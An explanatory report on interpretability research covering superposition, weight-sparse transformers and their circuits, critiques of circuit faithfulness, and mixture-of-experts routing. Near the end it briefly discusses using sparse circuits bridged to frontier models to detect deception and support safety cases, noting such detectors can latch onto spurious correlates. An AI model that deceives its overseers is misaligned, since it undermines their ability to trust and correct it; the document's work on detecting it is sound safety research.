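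Studies of larger networks disagree. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But the robust models' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

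Bereska and colleagues instead counted effective features, using the entropy measure they had applied to Pythia. In small networks that classified images into two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the count. With ten classes, it lowered the count by up to 60 percent, though wide enough networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, it cut the count by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The rise disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide. They conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to networks with spare capacity and removes features from those without it. However, their measure can also rise if a network uses the same features more evenly.

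The two studies used different images and different indirect measures, and Shi and colleagues consider the question unresolved for deep networks. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the measures cause the disagreement.

Greater robustness also doesn't prove that a network has less superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. In the paper's artificial classification task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the network had as many dimensions as classes. But real networks may have other weaknesses, which adversarial training could fix without changing how features overlap.

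Stevinson and colleagues also found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can reduce the number of dimensions a network uses. They trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions to distinguish ten classes, and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the final representation fell from 29 to 6. The overlaps between class directions also predicted the pattern of successful attacks much better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79.

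### Width stays scarce

Activation functions and penalties meant to separate features affect where or how features overlap, or which ones the network keeps, but they don't add neurons. As long as the data contain more useful features than the layer has room for, separating some means hiding, merging or dropping others. If this scarcity is the main obstacle, separation should hurt performance less in wider layers. Jermyn and colleagues' small networks fit this prediction, since making their neurons more monosemantic slightly raised the loss only in the narrower ones. Ordinary dense layers need more computation as they widen, so a practical remedy probably has to reduce the computation needed for each extra neuron, for example by fixing most weights at zero or by computing only some of the neurons on each input.

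## How weight-sparse transformers are trained and what their circuits look like

Fixing most weights at zero lets a network have many more neurons without more connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For simple tasks, the models learned circuits that a person can follow weight by weight.

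### Training with most weights at zero

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. They learn to predict the next token of Python code that GPT-4 models wrote. Part of this code is deliberately simple and repetitive, in the hope that small models would form interesting circuits.

Each training step updates the weights with the AdamW optimizer, then keeps those with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The last two are set to zero, but they can become nonzero again because they still receive gradients. If the next update raises the third weight to 0.6 and leaves the second at −0.5, the third is kept and the second is set to zero.

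Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit on nonzero weights also applies to biases and token embeddings. One exception is a dense table that scores every next token given only the current one, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise which pairs of tokens are common. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has a simple meaning because it is the score for one pair of tokens.

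The researchers also limited how many activations could be nonzero, though much less strictly than they limited the weights. They kept only the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and among the neurons and attention channels inside the layer. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the tradeoff between performance and interpretability.

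### Why few connections should keep a concept in one place

A neuron in an ordinary MLP layer of this width has 2,048 input and 2,048 output weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

Suppose a concept's direction is spread evenly over 100 residual-stream axes, which Gao and colleagues call channels. A neuron needs 100 output weights to write the concept. A neuron could read it with fewer weights, but reading fewer channels weakens the signal and worsens interference from other concepts. If the concept has a channel to itself, writing and reading it take one weight each. Each matrix can have only a fixed number of nonzero weights, so spreading a concept over many channels leaves fewer weights for other uses. Using several neurons for a concept when one would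 do wastes weights in the same way.

Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream and its matrices would turn most of the zeros into nonzero values and exceed the limit on nonzero weights.

None of this rules out superposition. Hänni and colleagues construct a network that computes many ANDs with shared neurons, each of which reads only a small random subset of the inputs, so computation in superposition doesn't always need dense weights.

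### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quote, whichever opened it. In another, it must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set, or with "+=" if it is a string. Others test whether the model can tell if the code is inside a list or a dictionary, or if a line that ends in "True" began with "while" or "return".

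In work on weight-sparse transformers, a circuit consists of nodes connected by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are very small, so even a circuit in which one neuron reads from one residual channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges.

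To find a circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch. A node that is switched off keeps a constant activation, equal to its average over the training data. Each switch depends on an adjustable number τ and is on if τ is positive. Gradient descent can't train such a switch directly, because small changes in τ usually have no effect, so the procedure calculates gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve. The switches minimise

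task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets the price of a node. A final search adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which means an average probability of about 86 percent for the correct token (a geometric average). The same switches apply to every prompt and every token position. The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges that remain, averaged over the 20 tasks with a geometric mean.

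Using the average over all training data makes the test fairly demanding. A common alternative, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value on the other prompt of a matched pair. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the nodes that carry the name unchanged and fails to identify them. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. Early experiments with patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

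### Smaller circuits and weaker models

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model, and this ratio held over a range of target losses. The circuits are also necessary for the task, since ablating only a circuit's nodes made performance much worse.

Gao and colleagues compared models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. In a model of fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but also made the model less capable, as measured by its pretraining loss. When they made a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, the circuits became smaller and the loss fell. The wider model has more possible places for its nonzero weights, so it can represent more functions, and it has fewer nonzero weights per neuron. For example, doubling both dimensions of a matrix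 creates four times as many places for the same number of nonzero weights and halves the average number per neuron.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. With the number of weights fixed, training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

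Circuit size measures how many connections a task needs. It doesn't measure superposition, which depends on how many features the model represents per dimension and how much their directions overlap. A node in a small circuit could also serve several unrelated tasks. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other uses, although much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be useful. Another possibility is that the models are still too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while large sparse autoencoders have millions of latents.

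### Explaining single weights

Circuits for chosen tasks don't show what a model's weights do on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by sampling nonzero weights from the MLP layers and ablating them one at a time. For each weight, a language model read the contexts where ablation changed predictions most and wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

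The researchers checked the rule by restoring the weight only at positions where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight at all other positions could undo at most 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions and hold up on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
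|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model of Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | General text | 0.4% |

The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Part of the difference between them probably arises because dense models spread their computation over more weights. Very few single weights in the dense models had much effect, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise, which is itself an obstacle to understanding a dense model weight by weight. But even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no short rule that passed the test.

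### Closing a string

The simplest circuit that Gao and colleagues examined by hand closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the training code, an opening parenthesis followed by a quote is one token, and the embeddings of the single-quote and double-quote versions write to different residual channels.

| Step | Edges |
|---|---|
| Two neurons in the first MLP layer each read one of these channels, so one detects double quotes and the other single quotes | 2 |
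| Both neurons write to a "quote detector" channel and a "quote type" channel | 4 |
| An attention head in a later layer reads the detector as its key and the type as its value | 2 |
| The head writes the result to a channel at the last token | 1 |

Both neurons increase the value of the quote detector, so it is positive for either kind of quote. They change the value of the quote type in opposite directions, so it is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

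An attention head then carries the quote type from the start of the string to its end. The head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token to get a score for each. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and outputs the average of the tokens' values, weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the query at the last token is constant, and the key is high only at a quote. If there are 50 tokens and the opening quote's score is 8 higher than every other token's, its share is e⁸/(e⁸ + 49), or about 98 percent. The head therefore outputs little besides the quote type, and the sign of that output determines which closing quote the model predicts.

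The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges across the whole network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. One of its nodes has the same meaning throughout the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this node as a good example, and some other nodes in the circuit have additional meanings.

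Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they picked because the circuits looked simple. In the third, the model keeps track of whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The channels in this circuit have 100 edges, and they think it might be hard to understand without the task's data.

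### Counting brackets

The researchers used the circuit for closing lists to make a prediction about inputs they hadn't yet tried. The model must work out how many lists are open, because a flat list needs one closing bracket and a list inside another list needs two.

An attention channel in an early layer detects opening brackets. The head's query is nearly zero, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the average of the detector over the context. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth. A later head writes a signal for two closing brackets only if the average exceeds a threshold.

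An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a context of 20 tokens, a flat list averages 1/20, or 0.05, and a nested list averages 2/20, or 0.1. A threshold of 0.075 separates them. But in a context of 60 tokens, the nested list averages 0.033, which is lower than the short flat list's 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict a single closing bracket.

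As predicted, both the average and the probability of the correct answer fell in the full, unpruned model as nested lists grew to dozens of elements. Another prediction was that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, and adding one did lead the model to close a flat list with two brackets.

Long lists also misled dense models of similar capability. The researchers found this weakness by reading a circuit in a sparse model, which is some of the best evidence that studying sparse models can teach us about dense ones. It doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the context would have the same weakness, and long lists could be difficult for other reasons.

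The bracket circuit is also more complicated than a simple diagram of it suggests. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges, because they seemed redundant, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They checked that this did not hide superposition. However, the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that the pruning method itself can find circuits that the original model doesn't have.

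### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse models need much more computation than dense models of similar capability, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use them to explain existing dense models. They trained a sparse model together with bridges to a dense model, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of another working language model.

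The sparse model still learns to predict text, but training adds three terms to its loss. The first penalises errors in translating between the dense and sparse models, in both directions. For the second, a text passes through the first few layers of the dense model, crosses a bridge, and continues through the sparse one. For the third, it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. Both of these terms penalise differences between the final prediction and the dense model's own. With four attention and four MLP layers, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to mix the two models, but training uses only mixtures that cross between them once.

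The researchers tested the bridges by steering the dense model, which means changing its activations to change its output. They gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quote. In the matching sparse model, they calculated how the "quote type" channel would differ if the string had begun with a single quote. They translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. As they increased the strength of this addition, the probability that the dense model would close the string with a single quote rose steeply.

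The other test used a line ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. A channel in the sparse model tracks whether a line should end in a colon because it began with "if", "while" or "except". Moving this channel towards its value for "while True" also raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply.

These results show that a bridge can translate a meaningful change from one model to the other. They are weaker evidence that both models reach their answers in the same way, because training had already rewarded the sparse model for producing activations that the dense model could use, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. A direction can also steer a model without showing how the model computes that direction. Sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens, which is some indirect evidence that they work in the same way.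 Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as well as those of two dense models trained from different seeds.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, instead of training a second model. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few of the original inputs and outputs, so researchers can ablate it like a neuron. On GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits generally had fewer edges than those from methods that train a replacement for part of the network. Factoring the matrix also took less than 1 percent as much data as those methods.

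Most of these tests replaced a single matrix. Yan and colleagues replaced every attention and MLP matrix in just one model, the smallest GPT-2, and had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors added up. The method also leaves the inputs and outputs of each matrix unchanged, so if a neuron in the dense model is polysemantic, a short list of connections to it may still be hard to interpret.

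### Splitting neurons without adding weights

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether spreading the same number of weights over more neurons reduces interference. The researchers train a small dense network, replace each neuron with several copies, and divide the neuron's input weights among them so that no two copies share an input. They then remove the smallest weights to make up for the extra output connections, and continue training.

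In one task, the network receives 32 on-off inputs, divided into eight groups of four, and must report whether all four inputs in any group are on. A dense network with eight neurons was correct 78.7 percent of the time. Splitting each neuron in two and dividing its inputs between the two new neurons raised this to 99.4 percent when each group was kept together, and to 88.7 percent when the inputs were divided at random. The unsplit network received the same additional training, so longer training doesn't explain the gains.

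Kong and colleagues explain the gain by counting collisions, which occur when one neuron reads all the inputs of two groups. In the dense network, every neuron does this for every pair of groups. If each neuron instead reads a random half of many inputs, it reads all eight inputs of two four-input groups with a probability of about 1/2⁸. With twice as many neurons, the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 2⁷, or 128. For groups of k inputs and neurons split α ways, the factor is α^(2k−1).

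But random splitting also makes a neuron less likely to receive all the inputs of even one group. In this task, the chance that one of a neuron's two halves contains all four inputs of a given group is about 10 percent. With eight original neurons, about 43 percent of the groups would have no neuron that receives all their inputs. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, about 41 original neurons would be needed to cover all eight groups with 95 percent probability. Fewer collisions therefore can't fully explain the 88.7 percent. The network probably combines several neurons that each detect part of a group, and plots of its weights show the groups split between neurons.

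Kong and colleagues also measured the overlap between feature directions with the capacity score of Scherlis and colleagues, which gives a feature 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others. For eight groups, total capacity was 3.9 out of a maximum of 8 in the dense network, 7.0 after splitting by group and 6.8 after random splitting, so both splits greatly reduced overlap. The random split scored almost as well as the split by group but was less accurate, so how the inputs are divided must also affect accuracy.

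The method also helped small image classifiers, mainly when they had very few neurons. On pictures of clothing, random splitting raised accuracy from 63.5 to 79.8 percent in a network with three original neurons, but only from 82.8 to 84.9 percent in one with six. On another image dataset, the gains remained larger in wider networks when the number of classes also grew. This pattern would be expected if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons. It also agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that widening a model at a fixed number of nonzero weights lowers its loss, though Kong and colleagues did not test transformers.

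Limiting activations instead of weights can also produce interpretable neurons if the layer is wide enough. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active pass on their values. To test whether the neurons are interpretable, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then predict from that description whether the neuron would fire on new examples. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The score was 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 67 percent for a dense model of the same width, so width alone did little to make neurons interpretable.

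Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. Because they knew the original units, they could observe directly how compressing a layer mixes them.

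## Whether weight-sparse circuits are faithful, and what they cost

A small circuit helps us understand a model only if the model works that way. Pruning doesn't guarantee this, because it selects a few nodes that perform a task well while all the others are ablated, and those nodes may do something different in the full model. Jacob Drori's February 2026 LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that this happens.

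### A replication on simple stories

Drori trained three weight-sparse transformers and a dense one on simple stories. Each had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. The three tasks used ordinary English instead of code. In the first, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". In the second, it had to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the third, it had to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

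The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori then tried a nonsense version of the first task, in which the correct next word is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". There is no reason to expect the full model to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore somewhat informative, but a small circuit that performs well doesn't prove that the model has a mechanism for the task.

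Other circuits work differently from the model they came from. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name in the sentence. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the punctuation task, one node distinguishes questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence was a question.

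The most worrying result came from the "him" or "her" task. In all of Drori's pruning prompts, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, compared with 89 percent when the genders differed, so it must mostly match the first name.

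Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule. Adding same-gender prompts would probably fix this task. But a researcher often won't know which alternative rules fit the examples, and a faithful circuit should behave like the model without added prompts to rule them out.

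### How pruning can produce a misleading circuit

A commenter on Drori's post suggested that pruning exploits effects that normally cancel out. For example, after a female name, 15 nodes might each raise the score for "when" by 0.2 while another 15 each lower it by 0.2. In the full model these effects add up to zero, so the name doesn't affect how likely "when" is. If pruning keeps only the first 15 nodes, the score rises by 3, which multiplies the odds of "when" by about 20. The circuit would then show an effect that the full model doesn't have, even though all of the circuit's nodes come from that model.

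Layer normalisation can make the problem worse, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 30 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 3, and the stream has length 10. Dividing by the length gives 0.3. If pruning keeps only three of these nodes, their total is 0.3, and if the stream's length falls to 1, dividing by it still gives 0.3. The circuit, with a tenth of these nodes, then predicts the answer as confidently as the full model.

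Drori tested this by running the full model on the same text, saving the factors by which it rescaled its activations, and using those factors in the pruned model. In the example, this would leave only 0.03. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so ordinary pruning had been benefiting from the rescaling. But fixing the factors did not reliably make the circuits faithful. On same-gender prompts, it improved the circuits from a model with 3,072 dimensions but worsened those from a model with 1,024. Drori had tuned the pruning settings separately for each model, which may partly explain the difference.

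Gao and colleagues' own procedure has a similar loophole. After pruning, they rescale the circuit's final scores to suit the task, which could amplify a weak signal even with the normalisation factors fixed. They say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general.

### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

The commenter suggests that, instead of ablating all the other nodes at once, one can ablate random subsets of them or let an adversary choose the subset that harms the circuit most. A circuit should work whether or not those nodes are ablated. In the example with cancelling effects, restoring the other 15 nodes brings the score for "when" back to zero, which shows that the circuit fails when they are active. Restoring a random half of them would still leave a score of 1.5, so an adversary's choice is a stricter test.

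An adversary that chooses a new subset of nodes for every input can also be too strict. If a model has thousands of irrelevant nodes with small random effects, the adversary can always pick the ones that happen to be harmful on that input, and their combined effect could break a faithful circuit. The commenter therefore has the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, so the random effects mostly average out.

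In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use adversarial ablation to split a small dense language model's weights into components. In a post announcing the paper, they report that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the components that really determine the output. They think this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find.

Concerns about ablation predate weight-sparse models. A well-known circuit in a dense model predicts the recipient's name in sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. The researchers who found it reported that it accounted for 87 percent of the difference between the two names' scores. They had ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, but not the extra connections between heads inside it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* criticises such scores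 because they depend on choices like this one.

### How much the criticism affects the original circuits

Drori's experiments show that the pruning method is flawed, but as Drori points out, they say little about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. They also don't show how many of Gao and colleagues' circuits are misleading. Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used each node's average activation. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. (Another commenter had generally found the opposite, with averages giving smaller circuits.)

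Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. They compare them with causal scrubbing, a stricter standard with two requirements. Replacing an irrelevant node's activation with its value on any other input shouldn't matter, and neither should swapping two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. In early experiments, the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than the test that replaces activations with averages.

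To test the second requirement, they allowed each node in a circuit only two possible values. Many circuits still worked, but the results were noisy. Some nodes need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The restriction hurt circuits less in models with more nonzero weights, even though those circuits were larger. A smaller circuit therefore isn't necessarily simpler in every respect.

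Gao and colleagues argue that replacing activations with averages is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument would be convincing for random ablations, but the pruning method searches for ablations that help. Gao and colleagues ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings. This search could find helpful combinations even if they are rare.

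They also checked that ablating a circuit's nodes harms the full model. This check would expose the nonsense circuit, since the full model can't do that task. But it might miss a node that matters in both the model and the circuit, but for different reasons in each.

The circuits they studied by hand have better support. They predicted that long lists would cause bracket-counting errors, and this held in the full model, where nothing had been ablated that could have created the effect. In the circuit for closing strings, they treat an attention query as constant. Fixing that query at a constant value in the full model, across all the training data, raised the loss only about 18 percent as much as setting it to zero. These tests support the proposed mechanisms much more directly than a low task loss after pruning does.

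The claim that sparse models have circuits one sixteenth the size of those in dense models is less secure, because it relies on pruning for all 20 tasks. If pruning makes circuits too small in both kinds of model, the ratio might still be about right, but pruning may not affect both equally. Drori suggests modifying the pruning to find faithful circuits and then repeating the comparison.

### Interpreting weights without choosing a task

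Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work on single weights largely avoids these problems. They ablate one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model intact, so the method can't select a set of ablations that cancel out. They also use ordinary text, so they don't have to choose a task first.

But this method also involves a search, in which a language model proposes about 100 rules for when a weight matters and the procedure keeps the best one. That rule may fit the text by luck, and testing the rules on new text shows how often this happens. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 37 percent of the nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, 35 percent passed on one new sample, and 15 percent passed the strictest test. The corresponding shares for Pythia-70M were 12, 5 and 0.4 percent.

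*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of this work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports figures of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These match the results from one new sample, so they are probably too high, especially for the dense models. Between 85 and 90 percent of the variation in scores among the sparse models' weights persisted across samples, compared with 47 percent for Pythia.

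Looking at individual weights can reveal more than looking at neurons. One neuron in the sparse model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method found a separate rule for each weight, and several rules distinguish numbers by how many digits they have. The label "detects numbers" would be correct but would leave out this structure.

Most of the rules are very simple, such as whether the current token is a digit, and few use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None tracks a state such as being inside a string, although the circuit for closing strings contains a node that does. The method tests short programs that check nearby tokens, so it probably misses weights with more complex roles. The percentages also vary by up to 30 points on the less strict tests depending on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models scored higher than the dense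 ones with all four rule-writing models tried. Even a rule that correctly describes when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

Single weights in dense models are harder to interpret partly because of interference weights, connections that exist only because features overlap. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, demonstrates an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so selecting only the largest would miss some important ones and include some harmful ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the lack of interference weights a major advantage of weight-sparse models.

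### The superposition that remains

Removing interference between a model's chosen units doesn't ensure that each unit has only one meaning. Some concepts in Gao and colleagues' models remain spread over several nodes, possibly because a little superposition is always useful or because the models are too narrow.

A little superposition could be useful because small groups of nodes provide many more codes than single nodes. A residual stream with 2,048 channels can give 2,048 concepts their own channel, but it has about 2.1 million pairs of channels. A neuron needs two weights instead of one to read a concept from a pair. The extra weights might be worthwhile for a rare concept that few neurons use and that other concepts seldom interfere with.

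If narrowness causes the spreading, wider models should show less of it. Circuits shrink when a model gets wider with the same number of nonzero weights, but this doesn't show whether concepts overlap less. A better test would give a model about as many channels as a large sparse autoencoder has latents, which can be millions. A matrix connecting one million channels to another million has a trillion entries. Nearly all would be zero, but current hardware can't take much advantage of that.

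### Why scattered zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. On hardware that doesn't skip zeros, about 999 of every 1,000 multiplications by a weight in the sparsest models are wasted on zeros.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because graphics processors get most of their speed from units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A block can have as many as 32,768 entries (128 by 256), and about 33 of them would be nonzero in the sparsest models. Since the nonzero weights are scattered, there are few empty blocks to skip.

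The processor's general-purpose cores can handle weights individually, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Based on these rates alone, the general-purpose cores should finish sooner whenever fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they did so only below about 1 percent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

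Tensor Cores have a special mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four entries. It can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. They think even a chip designed for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic.

Training also takes extra computation and memory. The procedure computes an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero, to decide which weights to keep. The optimizer stores running averages for all of them, and training starts with a dense model. Many neurons stop firing during training, which wastes more computation. Gao and colleagues expect that better software and optimization methods could reduce this overhead, but they had not found a way to do so without making training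 worse.

### How far the method has scaled

Weight-sparse models were still limited to tens of millions of nonzero weights when Gao and colleagues presented their work at ICML in 2026, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't report a larger one that overcomes this limit. The original GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, thousands of times more, though newer models can match its performance with far fewer.

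More computing power might not be enough. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, because each node is so small. People would probably need AI systems to help interpret them. Some behaviour may not have a simple description.

Sparse activations may be a more efficient alternative to sparse weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small language models and found that reducing the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 raised the loss only slightly. Making the MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide offset the increase. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the correct next word at least 95 percent of its original probability. But they tested these circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so the circuits could be misleading in the same way as Drori's. They also used ordinary dense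 attention layers and trained the models only on simple children's stories.

### What weight-sparse models could be used for

Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of interpretable models with capabilities up to the level of GPT-3, but they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model with sparse weights. If sparse and dense transformers learn similar mechanisms, researchers could study these smaller models to learn what to look for in a frontier model. Gao and colleagues also think that fully understanding a model as capable as GPT-3 could contribute to a general theory of cognition.

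They also propose connecting a sparse model to a frontier model with bridges and training the sparse model on a narrow set of tasks that matter for safety, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This would require much less computation than explaining everything the frontier model does, and the results could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

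Faithfulness would be especially important for a circuit meant to detect deception. If every example of deception in the data also mentions money, a circuit that detects mentions of money would fit the examples as well as one that detects deception. Similarly, choosing the opposite gender to the second name worked on all of Drori's original prompts. Before relying on the circuit in a safety case, researchers would need to test it on examples that contain deception or mentions of money but not both, and compare its behaviour with that of the frontier model.

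## Whether mixture-of-experts routing reduces superposition

Weight-sparse models are slow because current hardware spends most of its time multiplying by zero. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of neurons, which saves computation efficiently on the same hardware. If networks use superposition because computing every neuron on every input takes a lot of computation, these models should use less of it. Some evidence suggests that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense layers, but studies so far don't show that whole language models have less superposition.

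A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP layer with several separate ones, the experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), each weighted by a share gᵢ that depends on its score:

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x)

For example, each layer of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each and runs eight experts per token. The layer therefore has 98,304 neurons but computes only 6,144 of them for any one token. Its routing sparsity is 8/128, or about 0.06.

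Training usually includes a load-balancing loss that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. Without it, the router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little.

### What an idle neuron costs

A small calculation shows why Elhage and colleagues expected experts to reduce superposition. Suppose a layer reads and writes vectors with 1,000 dimensions, so a neuron needs about 2,000 multiplications per token. Two independent features are each active on 1 percent of tokens. Over a million tokens, the layer needs this many multiplications:

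| Neurons the layer computes | One neuron shared by both features | One neuron for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons on every token | 2,000 million | 4,000 million |
| Only neurons with an active feature | 39.8 million | 40 million |

In an ordinary layer, giving two features separate neurons instead of a shared one doubles the number of multiplications. If inactive neurons require no multiplications, the increase is only 0.5 percent. The extra multiplications all occur on the hundred or so tokens where both features are active, and on those tokens the features would interfere with each other in a shared neuron.

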